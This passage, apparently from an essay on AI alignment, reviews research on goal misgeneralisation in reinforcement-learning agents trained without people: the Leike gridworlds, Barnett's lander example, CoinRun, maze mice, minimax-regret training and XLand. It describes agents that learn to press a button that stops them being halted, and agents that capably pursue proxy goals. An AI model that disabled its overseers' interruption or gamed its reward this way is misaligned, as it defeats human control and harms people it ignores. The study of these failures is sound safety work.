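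One of these environments represents a warehouse where someone often has to halt the agent so that it doesn't collide with workers. The workers do not appear in the environment. The agent sees only a corridor square that halts it half the time, and a button, off the direct path, that disables the halting. It gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step. Episodes last at most 100 steps, so a halted agent ends up with −100. The agent therefore earns much more reward on average by going out of its way to press the button. The performance function counts only the episodes without a halt, so the detour only lowers the agent's score. Leike and colleagues report that the two learning agents they tried became quite good at earning visible reward, but scored poorly on the performance functions of their specification problems. They expected this because neither agent had any way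 to find out what the reward left out.

### The red crater and the blue suit

Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI alignment, has drawn a more general conclusion from the same gap. He thinks a solution to *inner alignment*, the problem of getting a trained system to serve the reward function its designers trained it on, whatever that function is, would depend in part on human values. The solution can seem independent of them, because an alien civilisation with very different reward functions would face the same problem and could presumably solve it the same way.

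He counts an agent as inner aligned if it avoids catastrophes in tests that differ from its training. He defines a catastrophe as an outcome so bad that we would rather the agent failed completely. The tests contain states that were not in training, so the agent has to extrapolate the reward to them, and many extrapolations fit the training data equally well. An extrapolation is correct if it avoids the outcomes people would call catastrophic, but the training data do not show which outcomes those are. He concludes that this information has to come from human preferences.

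Barnett gives the example of an agent that learns to land a spacecraft on a landing pad. In training, every pad is red and has flags around it. The designers intend the flags to define a landing pad, but on a later mission the lander may veer towards a distant red crater. The agent could not have learned from its training whether the colour or the flags mattered. Barnett argues that people find the flags the more natural answer because of their own preferences about what a landing pad should be. He grants that the problem disappears if training data match deployment exactly, but that would mean letting the agent learn in the real world, which designers usually consider impossible or unsafe.

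In the discussion that followed, Barnett added that some failures are acceptable and others are not, and that he saw no way to tell them apart without inferring our values. A lander that crashes is a loss, but we would prefer it to one that works intelligently against us. One reader warned against concluding too quickly that a problem requires information about values, since designers might be able to build an AI that only ever has small effects without specifying everything people care about.

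The gem robot example suggests that the truth is somewhere between these two views. Its designers could get the right route without a theory of human values, using only a concept of a person and a large enough penalty. But training without humans gives the robot no way to get even this small amount of information about what people want.

Another commenter gave a version of the lander story that closely resembles the gem robot example. Suppose the designers write the reward function as explicit code that returns 1 if the lander is between two yellow triangles, which are the flags, and 0 otherwise. To discourage landing on an astronaut, who wears a blue spacesuit, they add a rule that any blue pixel below the lander scores −10. But training contains no astronauts or anything else blue.

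The rule is therefore in the code but not in the training data. The commenter explained that ordinary training loses information because it uses the reward function only at the finite number of points the agent visits. A system that learned only from those values would not learn the rule, and one that could read the code would discover it but might not be motivated to follow it. As a remedy, the commenter proposed a system that generates possible actions, predicts what the screen would show after each, and runs the written function on the prediction. If the result is negative, the system shuts down automatically.

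### Simplicity as a rule of extrapolation

Barnett considers the reply that a trained agent may extrapolate according to the simplest reward function that fits its training, and that this may usually be the one the designers intended. He raises some technical difficulties, which he regards as arguably minor. For instance, a function's simplicity depends on the language used to write it, and often no procedure can calculate it. His main objection is that simplicity has no necessary connection to which failures people care about.

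Training could plausibly favour simple goals because more of a network's possible settings achieve them. In a network with only three adjustable numbers, each possible setting is a point in three-dimensional space. A goal that fixes one of the numbers is achieved by a surface of settings, while a goal that fixes two is achieved by only a line. A search through this space is more likely to find the surface. This idea was proposed as an untested guess, and a reader replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how many settings would work.

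Even if simplicity does guide extrapolation, it selects the wrong function for the gem robot. People are absent from its training, so the simplest hypothesis is that they make no difference to the reward. The intended reward adds a clause about people to the training reward, and in nearly any language a rule is longer with an extra clause than without it. The designers have a better chance with the lunar lander, because "red" and "between flags" are similar in length and either could be selected.

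An exception would be a short rule that implies both parts, such as "do what the designers want", which covers the gem, the moves and the person without listing them. An agent could follow this rule only if it had a concept of designers and what they want. An agent that started with random weights and trained in a world without people has had no occasion to form that concept. Even if it had, the training reward would not favour the rule over plain gem collecting.

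### Consulting the written reward

The proof doesn't cover the commenter's planning system, because that system applies the reward function to predicted situations that training never reached. If the gem robot worked this way and its designers had written the penalty, it would calculate −9.4 for the short route and 0.2 for the detour, and take the detour. In the terms used earlier for heuristics and values, the designers would have installed the value directly, and the robot would only have to learn to predict.

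The robot's designers would have to set the score that triggers a shutdown well below the score of the longest ordinary journey and well above −9. A journey of 11 moves with nobody in the way scores 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, so a robot that shuts down at any negative score would not carry out this harmless errand.

A larger difficulty is that the forecasts also come from training. A model that has learned to predict pictures of bare grey ground may fill in grey ground where the astronaut is standing, so the function finds no blue pixel and allows the landing. The rule is also only as good as the designers' description. It fails to protect an astronaut in a white suit, and it forbids landing on a blue tarpaulin. For the gem robot, "drives through a person" is easy to write in a simulator that keeps a list of where everyone is. No such list exists for a real building, so the robot would need another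 part to recognise people, which the designers would have to train on data that includes people.

The remedy is good when those conditions are met. The underdetermination argument applies to agents whose behaviour comes from a policy shaped by past rewards, the kind Turner and Steiner discuss. If a system instead checks each plan against a function people wrote, the argument does not apply as long as the function is right and the system's predictions are accurate.

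### Is this just ordinary generalisation?

One participant in the discussion told Barnett that his point made sense but seemed to be about alignment in general, not inner alignment. One could also argue that it isn't specific to alignment, because every learner has to guess beyond its data. For example, a robot trained only on dry floors has no information about ice, but people don't usually treat this as a deep problem about values.

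This is logically correct. The proof about R and R′ does not mention people and would work just as well for ice. But if the robot keeps learning after it leaves the simulator, it will lose reward when it slips on ice because it will take longer to reach the gem. Driving through a person won't reduce its training reward as long as the collision doesn't slow it down. The short route will still score 0.6 in the real building, and further training on the same reward will strengthen the habit. If the designers had included the penalty, the robot would improve, but only after it had hit someone.

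The two failures also look different from outside. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction, credited to Paul Christiano, between *benign* failures, in which the agent doesn't behave capably in the new situation, and *malign* ones, in which it capably pursues something the designers didn't intend. A robot that slides about on ice fails benignly, while one that drives efficiently through a person to reach the gem fails malignly. *Goal misgeneralisation* refers to malign failures. For example, an agent trained in the platform game CoinRun ran skilfully to the end of the level and ignored the coin it was supposed to collect.

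### Training on the levels an agent handles worst

If training gives too little weight to the revealing situations, designers could give them more. Suppose people appear in a share p of the gem robot's training levels, always on the short route, and the designers now train on the intended reward. A robot that ignores people loses 9.6 reward in each of these levels and none in the rest, so it loses an average of 9.6p per level. At p = 0.001 that is 0.0096, less than a tenth of the penalty for a single move. If the robot saved a tenth of a move per level elsewhere, it would average more reward than one that took people into account but didn't save those moves.

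Rare levels are also easy to miss. At p = 0.001, more than three in four batches of 256 levels would have no person in them. But as long as p is above zero, a training process could search for levels with people. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study how to do this.

The true goal is the one the designers intend, and the proxy goal is another goal that usually calls for the same behaviour. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal does substantially worse on the true goal than the best policy for that goal would. For the gem robot, the proxy goal is the training reward. Levels without people are non-distinguishing, and the level with someone on the short route is distinguishing. Training consists mostly of non-distinguishing levels, and deployment mostly of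 distinguishing ones.

Standard training looks for a policy with a high average return over a fixed mix of levels. No real training process finds the exact optimum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider training that finds some policy within a small margin ε of the best average. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and prove that if the share of distinguishing levels is at most ε, a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere can fall within the margin. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most the share of distinguishing levels, which is at most ε. The same policy does badly in deployment, where distinguishing levels are common.

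The gem robot's returns are on a different scale, but the same reasoning applies. At p = 0.001, ignoring people lowers a robot's average return by 0.0096, so designers who accept any robot within 0.01 of the best average will accept one that ignores people. They will reject it at p = 0.01, where the loss is 0.096. The theorem shows that a bad policy can pass, but not that training will find it, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they do not model which passing policy a network tends to learn.

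Their alternative uses *regret*, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible return in a level:

regret(policy, level) = best return any policy can get in the level − return of this policy

An adversary chooses the levels on which the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to keep its regret low on those levels. This objective is called minimax expected regret. If a gem robot ignored people, the adversary would always pick the level with the person, because the regret there is 0.2 − (−9.4) = 9.6. The average regret from ignoring people would then rise from 9.6p to 9.6.

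Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a guarantee for this objective. If the agent observes which level it is in, some policy is best in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the mix it encounters in deployment. A weaker version of the guarantee holds when the agent sees only part of its level.

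Because the adversary looks for high regret rather than low scores, it has no reason to choose levels that nobody can solve, such as a maze where walls cut off the goal. These levels produce the lowest scores but teach the agent nothing, and their regret is zero because every policy is equally good in them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that looked for low scores, the resulting agents didn't become capable in any kind of level.

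### Mice, cheese and keys

The experiments use three kinds of randomly generated maze on a 13 × 13 grid, with a mouse as the agent. In the first, the mouse gets reward for reaching a piece of cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner is the proxy goal. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the mouse can learn to go to the dish rather than to the cheese. In the third, the mouse gets reward only for opening chests, which requires keys. Training levels mostly have few keys and many chests, so a mouse that collects every key does well.

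Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0% and 100%. They tested each mouse only on distinguishing levels. The last column shows roughly how large the share had to be before standard training produced mice that pursued the true goal.

| Maze | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share needed by standard training |
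|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | cheese in the top-left corner | cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | cheese on the dish | cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the mice still did well on non-distinguishing levels. On distinguishing levels they skilfully pursued the corner, the dish or the keys, so they had not simply become lost. The dish result depends partly on the design of the mouse's input, which shows the dish in six identical layers and the cheese in only one. This encourages the network to rely on the dish.

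The regret-based methods keep a store of levels and replay those where the mouse's regret seems highest. One of them, ACCEL, also makes small edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the edited versions if their regret is high. In the corner maze, every regret-based method generalised correctly at a share of 1%, a tenth of what standard training needed. The best combination was ACCEL with an exact calculation of the highest possible return in each level. It generalised correctly in all three mazes at every share above zero that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. For some of the methods, maps of one mouse's performance for each position of the cheese still showed positions where it did poorly.

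Designers usually don't know the highest possible return in a level. The practical version of the method instead uses the best return the agent has achieved in that level, and in the maze with keys and chests this made ACCEL do worse than standard training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely earned a high return there by luck, and the method underestimated the agent's regret.

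The same thing could happen with people. Suppose the gem robot has always driven straight through the person. Its best and current returns in that level are both −9.4, so the estimated regret is zero. The adversary would then treat the most revealing level in the store as one where no higher return is possible, at least until the robot happened to try the detour.

### When no level contains a person

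At p = 0, the average loss from ignoring people is 9.6 × 0 = 0, and reweighting cannot change this because multiplying a weight of zero still gives zero. The experimental results are consistent with this. Methods that replay levels can favour distinguishing levels only after the generator has produced some. ACCEL's edits in the main experiments did not help at p = 0 either, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues had prevented them from turning a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

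They also tried ACCEL without that restriction, so that an edit could move the cheese to a random place or change the numbers of keys and chests, regardless of what the generator usually produced. The store then filled with distinguishing levels even when the generator produced none, whether regret was exact or estimated. So the method may still work with a generator that never produces distinguishing levels, provided something else can create them.

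The editor could do this because the simulator already allowed the cheese to be anywhere. An editor for the gem robot could put a person on the short route if the simulator included people. If the editor can only arrange walls, floors and gems, no sequence of edits will produce a person. The minimax regret guarantee likewise covers every mix of levels, but only levels within the space that the designers specified. If no level in that space contains a person, a robot that would drive through people can have zero regret on all of them.

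Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can train in distinguishing levels once they have identified them. They say other assumptions may be needed if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, and cite as an example research on agents that notice when a situation is unfamiliar and ask an expert for help, though asking has a downside. They also assume that the reward is reliable in distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases. If designers left out the penalty, an adversary that finds the level with the person does not help them, because the robot's regret on the training reward is zero there too.

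Minimax regret is therefore promising when people are rare in training, and it could let a handful of levels with people strongly influence the agent. If the environment has no people, designers must first add them to the simulator and specify how the reward depends on them. They must do this for each way in which people matter, including signals such as a raised hand.

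## What trained agents did when their environment changed

Training can leave open how an agent will behave in some situations. To find out what agents do in those situations, researchers have trained them in small games, then changed the games and observed their behaviour. Nearly all of these games contain no people, so the results concern objects such as coins, cheese and paddles, and applying them to humans requires a further inference.

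### Three outcomes and a way to tell them apart

An agent in an unfamiliar situation may lose its competence and get stuck, stay competent but pursue a proxy for the intended goal (goal misgeneralisation), or do what its designers intended. A low score shows that the agent did not do what they intended, but it does not distinguish between the first two outcomes.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave this difference a formal definition. They compare two explanations of the path that an agent took:

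explained by a goal: P(path) = sum over goals of P(path | goal) × prior probability of the goal

explained by a fixed rule: P(path) = sum over rules of P(path | rule) × prior probability of the rule

A rule here is any mapping from positions to moves, whether or not it is useful. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little reward and the goal explanation is, on average, more probable.

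They tried the definition on four policies in a small grid. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

| What the policy does | Explained by a goal | Explained by a fixed rule | Probability that it has a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training maze | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Walks to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
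| Gets stuck when it starts somewhere new | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Reaches the goal from anywhere | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

By this measure, a policy that walks to the goal's old position is as purposeful as one that finds the goal wherever it is. The calculation is feasible because the only candidate goals are the squares of one small grid. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so in their other experiments they inferred a likely goal from the agents' behavior.

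### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues adapted Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels, for those experiments. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, against a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

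The coin stayed in the same position across otherwise varied training levels. Placing it at random in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. Regret-based training, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues later tested in generated mazes, can also reduce it. Even when trained without randomly placed coins, the CoinRun agent missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin probably attracted it slightly.

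The agent might have been heading for the end wall rather than just going right, since both goals fit this behaviour. Langosco and colleagues examined the two parts of its network, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated future reward. Over 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, but the actor moved the agent through it in all 114 cases where the agent got that far. The two parts had learned different proxies from the same reward, so designers can't infer an agent's goal from its own estimates of future reward.

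In the maze experiments, a mouse trained with cheese always in the top-right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear in a larger region around the corner during training. The mice improved as the region grew, but they kept using location until the region was quite large. Another mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases, not counting mazes where the red line blocked the way.

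In the game with keys and chests, each chest uses up one key. The agent trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys and was tested on levels with twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the top-right corner of the screen, which only showed what it was carrying.

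Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour a proxy over the intended goal when the proxy is easier to learn, either because it relies on simpler features or because the agent achieves it more often. The keys fit this explanation well because an agent must find a key before it can open a chest. Later experiments have studied agents with longer training histories. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* covers agents that learn to pursue one object or two in succession.

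### The colour of the line

The mouse that preferred the yellow gem seemed to have learned a colour instead of a shape. To find out why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. The maze was five squares by five, with no dead ends and with objects in pure colours. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object and a randomly moving one about 96, so it was easy to see whether an agent was still competent.

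Researchers first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the *random seed*, the number that starts the random-number generator. The seed determined each agent's initial network weights and the levels it trained on. As in the original experiment, most agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

This happens because the network receives the image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A screen makes yellow by combining red and green light, so a network can find a yellow line in either the red grid or the green one and earn the same reward. If it uses the green grid, it still treats a green line as the goal but may barely detect a red one.

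Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this by training another 100 agents against black backgrounds and offering them a red line and a green one. Among the agents with a clear preference, about half chose each colour. The strength of this colour preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly the agents preferred the gem to the red line. The choice of grid therefore explains much, but far from all, of the original result. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

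They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids, and tested each one with 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. All 512 went through the same training procedure, so the designers could not have identified this agent from the procedure alone. The toy model of the gem robot had the same weakness, because its response to people depended on a randomly chosen starting value.

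### Inside a maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the network of one of the mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network had 3.5 million adjustable numbers, and in training the cheese had always been somewhere in the top-right five-by-five block of squares. Turner, the shard theorist, supervised the project.

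They placed the cheese outside that block, in mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Over about 5,200 mazes, the mouse reached the cheese, the intended goal, 71.4% of the time, so always guessing "cheese" would be right equally often. A simple statistical model that used three distances in the maze to predict the mouse's choice was right 82.4% of the time. This moderate improvement shows that the mouse's choice of goal depended partly on the situation.

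The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped to predict the mouse's choice even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps along the path. This is surprising because only the number of steps matters to an agent that weighs the length of each route. The mouse seems to have sought cheese more when the cheese was close on the screen, which fits shard theory's view that learned influences are active in certain contexts.

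About halfway through the network, the image has become 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers. Mini and colleagues found that eleven of these grids track the position of the cheese. They replaced the values in these eleven grids with those from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers to a high value often sent the mouse to the part of the maze that matched the number's position in its grid.

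The mouse's representation of cheese carries weight, in the sense used earlier for references to humans, because changing it changes what the mouse does. The edit would not have affected a mouse that followed a rule such as "turn right at forks". Editing the network gave only partial control, and it worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must track cheese too. Subtracting the pattern that cheese produces made the mouse seek cheese less, but adding more of the pattern had no effect.

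The mouse therefore doesn't fit neatly under either "heuristic" or "value". It could find its way to a target that Mini and colleagues had moved, as an agent with a value would, but whether it tried depended partly on how close the target looked. It also had two goals at once, reaching the cheese and going to the corner, and a designer who saw it reach the cheese in ten mazes could easily have missed the second.

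### Atari agents that failed at easier games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) made games easier, which addresses the possibility that these agents failed because the tests were harder than the training. They altered the memory of old Atari games as they ran, producing more than 224 variations of over 33 games. In one variation of *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a road, the cars stand still. In one variation of *Kangaroo*, where a mother kangaroo climbs to her joey, the monkeys and coconuts that can kill her are gone.

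In the clearest example, agents trained on Pong, a simple form of table tennis, learned to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height closely follows the ball's. When Delfosse and colleagues froze the opponent whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent, the agents did worse, even though the ball remained in full view. Maps of which parts of the image affect a network's choices would not have revealed this problem, because they highlight the ball as well as both paddles.

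In CoinRun, the agent kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal. The Pong agent was correctly trying to return the ball, but it relied on a proxy to locate the ball and could no longer play well when the proxy stopped working. An agent can therefore learn a heuristic that depends on a coincidental feature of its training environment without learning the wrong goal.

Delfosse and colleagues compared agents with about 130 people who were not professional players, using 15 games with one variation each. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the variation for 15 minutes each. The agents had trained on 200 million frames, which is more than five weeks of continuous play at the console's normal speed. People did better on 13 of the variations than on the original games, slightly worse on one, and clearly worse on a version of *Ms. Pac-Man* with a new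 maze. Even IMPALA, the method that held up best, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

Delfosse and colleagues chose these 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the comparison doesn't measure how often agents fail at easier games in general. Falling scores also don't show whether an agent is lost or pursuing a proxy. The people had an advantage from outside Atari, because they had seen roads and knew that a parked car is not dangerous. Some agents that used lists of objects instead of raw images did better. One such method's score fell by less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games, though it too did badly when the rules of a game changed.

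Delfosse and colleagues also mention that agents playing *Kangaroo* prioritise fighting enemies over rescuing the joey, which the researchers consider a mismatch with human goals. The game awards points for punching enemies, so the agents may simply have learned what was rewarded. An agent trained only on the score does not recognise the story of a mother and her child, which a person understands before scoring any points.

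*Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (Charniak, 2020) describes an earlier study in which an agent learned to play the Atari game *Amidar* with a fixed number of enemies. When the researchers removed one enemy, the agent never left its starting position and kept trying to walk into a wall.

### General skills from a world without people

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) showed that training without humans can produce much more than brittle tricks. The team built XLand, a three-dimensional world with ramps, platforms, coloured objects and up to three players, and generated its landscapes and games automatically. A game might reward a player for every moment that a purple sphere is near a yellow pyramid, or that the player can see an opponent. The other players were also programs. DeepMind (2021), where the team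 worked, said that the agents had needed no data from human play.

Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, each learning partly from the best agent of the generation before. The agents received their goal as part of their input, so they didn't have to infer it from past rewards. During training, an automatic filter chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent's current ability. The final agent scored some reward in every test task that a person could solve. It also coped with hide and seek and capture the flag, which were not among its training games.

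In one test, the agent had to get close to a purple pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp leading up. The level generator never produced an inaccessible floor like this in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues say the agent may have been searching for a hidden ramp, or may only have had a habit of moving objects around when nothing else worked. In another test, the agent had to put a purple cube near both a black cube and a yellow one while keeping those two apart. It shuffled the cubes for most of a minute until their arrangement met the goal, and then stopped. It received no reward signal during the test, so it must have recognised success from what it saw.

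This is good evidence that heuristics learned in a world without people can be useful in many situations. It counts against reading Steiner's argument as a claim that such agents would be helpless among people. Their competence makes the argument more pressing, because an agent that can improvise a ramp can also get past a barrier that someone put up for a reason.

Some of the agents' general habits also involved other players. An agent would often *tag* a player that held an object related to the agent's goal, whatever that player was trying to do. Tagging removes a player from the world for three seconds. Yet with more training, agents became less inclined to get in each other's way. When an agent could use either of two spheres and the other player needed one of them, the agent more often took the sphere that the other player did not need, even though this did not increase its reward on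 average.

Later systems have moved to worlds generated by neural networks. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that practises in interactive scenes created by one such network, Genie 3. A reward model based on Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, scores its attempts, and the agent then trains on the scored experience. It improved on nearly all its training tasks and on most tasks in natural landscapes held back for testing. Unlike training in XLand, this method depends on human data, because Gemini learned from it.

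*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) sets a harder challenge, in which agents must learn skills from games without being given a task, human demonstrations or outside knowledge of the game. None of the self-improvement methods it tests improves performance consistently across all the games. XLand's success owed much to a designed world with a clear reward for every task, and similar results are still hard to get without those conditions.

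### What it took to fix CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) claimed in *CoinRun* to have solved the CoinRun problem without giving the agent any reward information in the new levels. Their method, ACE, is proprietary, so the paper describes its inputs and outputs but not the algorithm.

The agent first trains as usual, with the coin always at the right. It then explores 50 levels with the coin in random places, receiving no reward, and saves what it sees in the first 50 steps of each. ACE compares these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produces two reward functions that both fit the training record. One rewards reaching the right-hand end, and the other rewards getting the coin. A person looks at an example of success under each and chooses the function that rewards getting the coin. The agent then trains for another 100,000 steps in levels with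 random coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random, with or without jumping | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE without the human choice | 65.4% |
| ACE with the human choice | 71.7% |

The agent without the human choice pursued the average of the two reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues attributed the small advantage of standard training over random movement to skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When the standard agent reached the end wall, it kept jumping there with the coin behind it. The ACE agent turned back for the coin in the same level. It still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, so "solving" overstates the result, but the agent's goal clearly changed.

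The human contributed one bit of information by choosing between two options. This was enough only because ACE had already found the right option. To do so, ACE needed images of levels where the coin was away from the end, as well as training data in which the coin coincided with reward.

A person in the gem robot's building meets only one of these conditions. The robot can collect images of people there, but its training record has no images of people, rewarded or unrewarded. A method that generates different explanations of past reward would be unlikely to produce "gems, but not through people", because the presence of people explains none of that reward. The designers would have to supply that value themselves, not just choose it from the explanations the method produced.

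### Confounded features and absent ones

In most of these experiments, the object that mattered was present in training. The CoinRun agent saw a coin in every level and earned reward each time it reached one. It could not tell the coin's contribution from that of the end of the level, because the two were *confounded*, meaning that they always occurred together. In a human-free environment, people are *absent*. A small extension of the gem robot's toy model shows what this changes. Let an agent score each place in a level by

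score = a × coin signal + b × end signal + c × person signal

Suppose the coin produces a signal of 1 in the network, and the end of the level, which is large and easy to recognise, produces a signal of 3. The network scores a place by multiplying the coin signal by a weight a and the end signal by a weight b, then adding the results. The rewarded place in training has both, so training only requires that a + 3b = 1. If both weights start at 0, each update changes b three times as much as a, and they settle at a = 0.1 and b = 0.3. When the coin and the end are later in different places, the coin alone scores 0.1 and the end alone scores 0.9, so the agent runs past the coin. The coin still influences it slightly, as it probably did the real agent.

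Moving the coin in some training levels adds the requirements a = 1 for the coin alone and 3b = 0 for the end alone. With enough training, even a small share of such levels determines a and b. The requirements still don't include c, because the person signal is 0 wherever the coin is placed.

Confounding and absence both leave one number undetermined, but they pose different problems for designers. A confounded object has affected the network's updates, so the network may have a usable representation of it. The maze-solving mouse ignored the cheese in more than a quarter of the test mazes, yet its network had eleven grids that tracked cheese, and a researcher could use them to steer the mouse. A network whose training included no people, either during reward training or before it, has had no comparable opportunity to form a representation of a person. Designers can fix confounding by rearranging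 what the simulator already contains, but they can't fix absence that way.

A few of the experiments tested agents on something that was missing from training. Agents trained in XLand, for example, had never encountered a place they could not escape. When Stooke and colleagues put a chasm between the agents and their goal, the agents fell in and stayed trapped, although they could have built a ramp across. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agents act as if they cannot get trapped. Training had given them no reason to avoid traps. Because falling in reduced their reward, further training with chasms would probably correct the mistake.

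The experiments support the claim that agents can remain competent while ignoring what their designers care about, and that designers may not notice this from training scores. They don't show how often an agent trained without people would harm a person, because none of them exposed such an agent to a person, or to anything representing one, and measured what it did.

### How an agent might treat a person

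An agent with no heuristic for people could act as if a person weren't there. An agent that finds yellow lines using the red grid has little or nothing to detect when a pure green line appears on a black background, because the line and the background are equally dark in that grid. Likewise, a robot that navigates by an electronic map of shelves and gems may receive no signal from a person standing between them. A person can also produce a clear signal inside the network that doesn't affect its choices, as when c is 0 in the toy model. In both cases, the gem robot takes the short route through the person.

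The agent could also treat the person as an obstacle, which is often better. If the warehouse cart has practised only with fixed obstacles, such as shelves, it will probably go around a worker too, but it may push the worker if it has learned that light boxes slide when pushed. In a version of king of the hill in XLand, agents stayed at the top and pushed the other player away whenever it came near. An agent that treats a person as an obstacle has no reason to respond to anything they say or signal.

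The agent could also treat the person as the familiar object that they most resemble. Charniak's experiments show that an agent's behaviour depends heavily on which situations its network treats as similar. An agent moved around an empty square room towards a goal, and the tests put the goal where it had never been in training. When the network received the room as a fixed map, moving the goal barely changed the input, so an agent trained on one goal position still headed there. Charniak then changed the input so that the agent was always at the centre of the map, and later built in the fact that the room works the same way when rotated or mirrored.

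| Method | Tests completed after 1 training game | After 16 training games |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, fixed map | 7% | 5% |
| Policy gradient, fixed map | 18% | 28% |
| Policy gradient, map centred on the agent | 35% | 90% |
| The same with rotation and mirroring built in | 89% | 100% |

The task was the same throughout. Apart from the switch from Q-learning to policy gradient, the only change was in which new situations the network treated as similar to old ones. In the lower rows, these were the situations that called for the same moves as the old ones.

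An XLand agent would probably treat a person as another player. It might leave them the sphere they need, or it might tag them for holding a sphere it wants. Tagged players in XLand return unharmed after three seconds, but nothing in a real building would do that for a person. A cart that learned to collect yellow crates might treat a worker in a yellow vest as a crate. Another cart, trained by the same procedure with a different random seed, might recognise crates by their edges and treat the same worker as a shelf.

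## Bringing humans in later: the order and pace of training

The warehouse company can give its cart experience with people by training it in empty simulations until it drives well, then adding simulated workers and a reward that depends on them. If this second stage replaces what the cart learned in the first, the argument's fourth premise is false, because the early heuristics no longer steer the cart when people are around. Experiments on agents trained in two stages give some evidence about whether this happens, although their stages differ in coloured shapes and involve no people.

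### Agents that learn one goal and then another

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in randomly generated 8 × 8 mazes, which the agents saw as images. Each maze contained a goal object with a set colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent gained 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other move, and an attempt ended after 200 moves. The networks started from random weights, so no earlier training on human data affected what they learned.

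The goals combined three colours (red, blue and black) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on each of the eight red or black goals, which produced 96 two-stage agents, or 108 agents including the original 12. They left out blue goals in the second stage because red and blue each occupy one colour channel of the image, so the results would have mirrored each other. For a later analysis, they trained 190 more agents in mazes that also contained a *distractor*, a second object that earned no reward, bringing the total to 298.

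Each test put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. Besides the 12 training goals, the objects included green ones and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. This gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and each agent attempted every pair 100 times.

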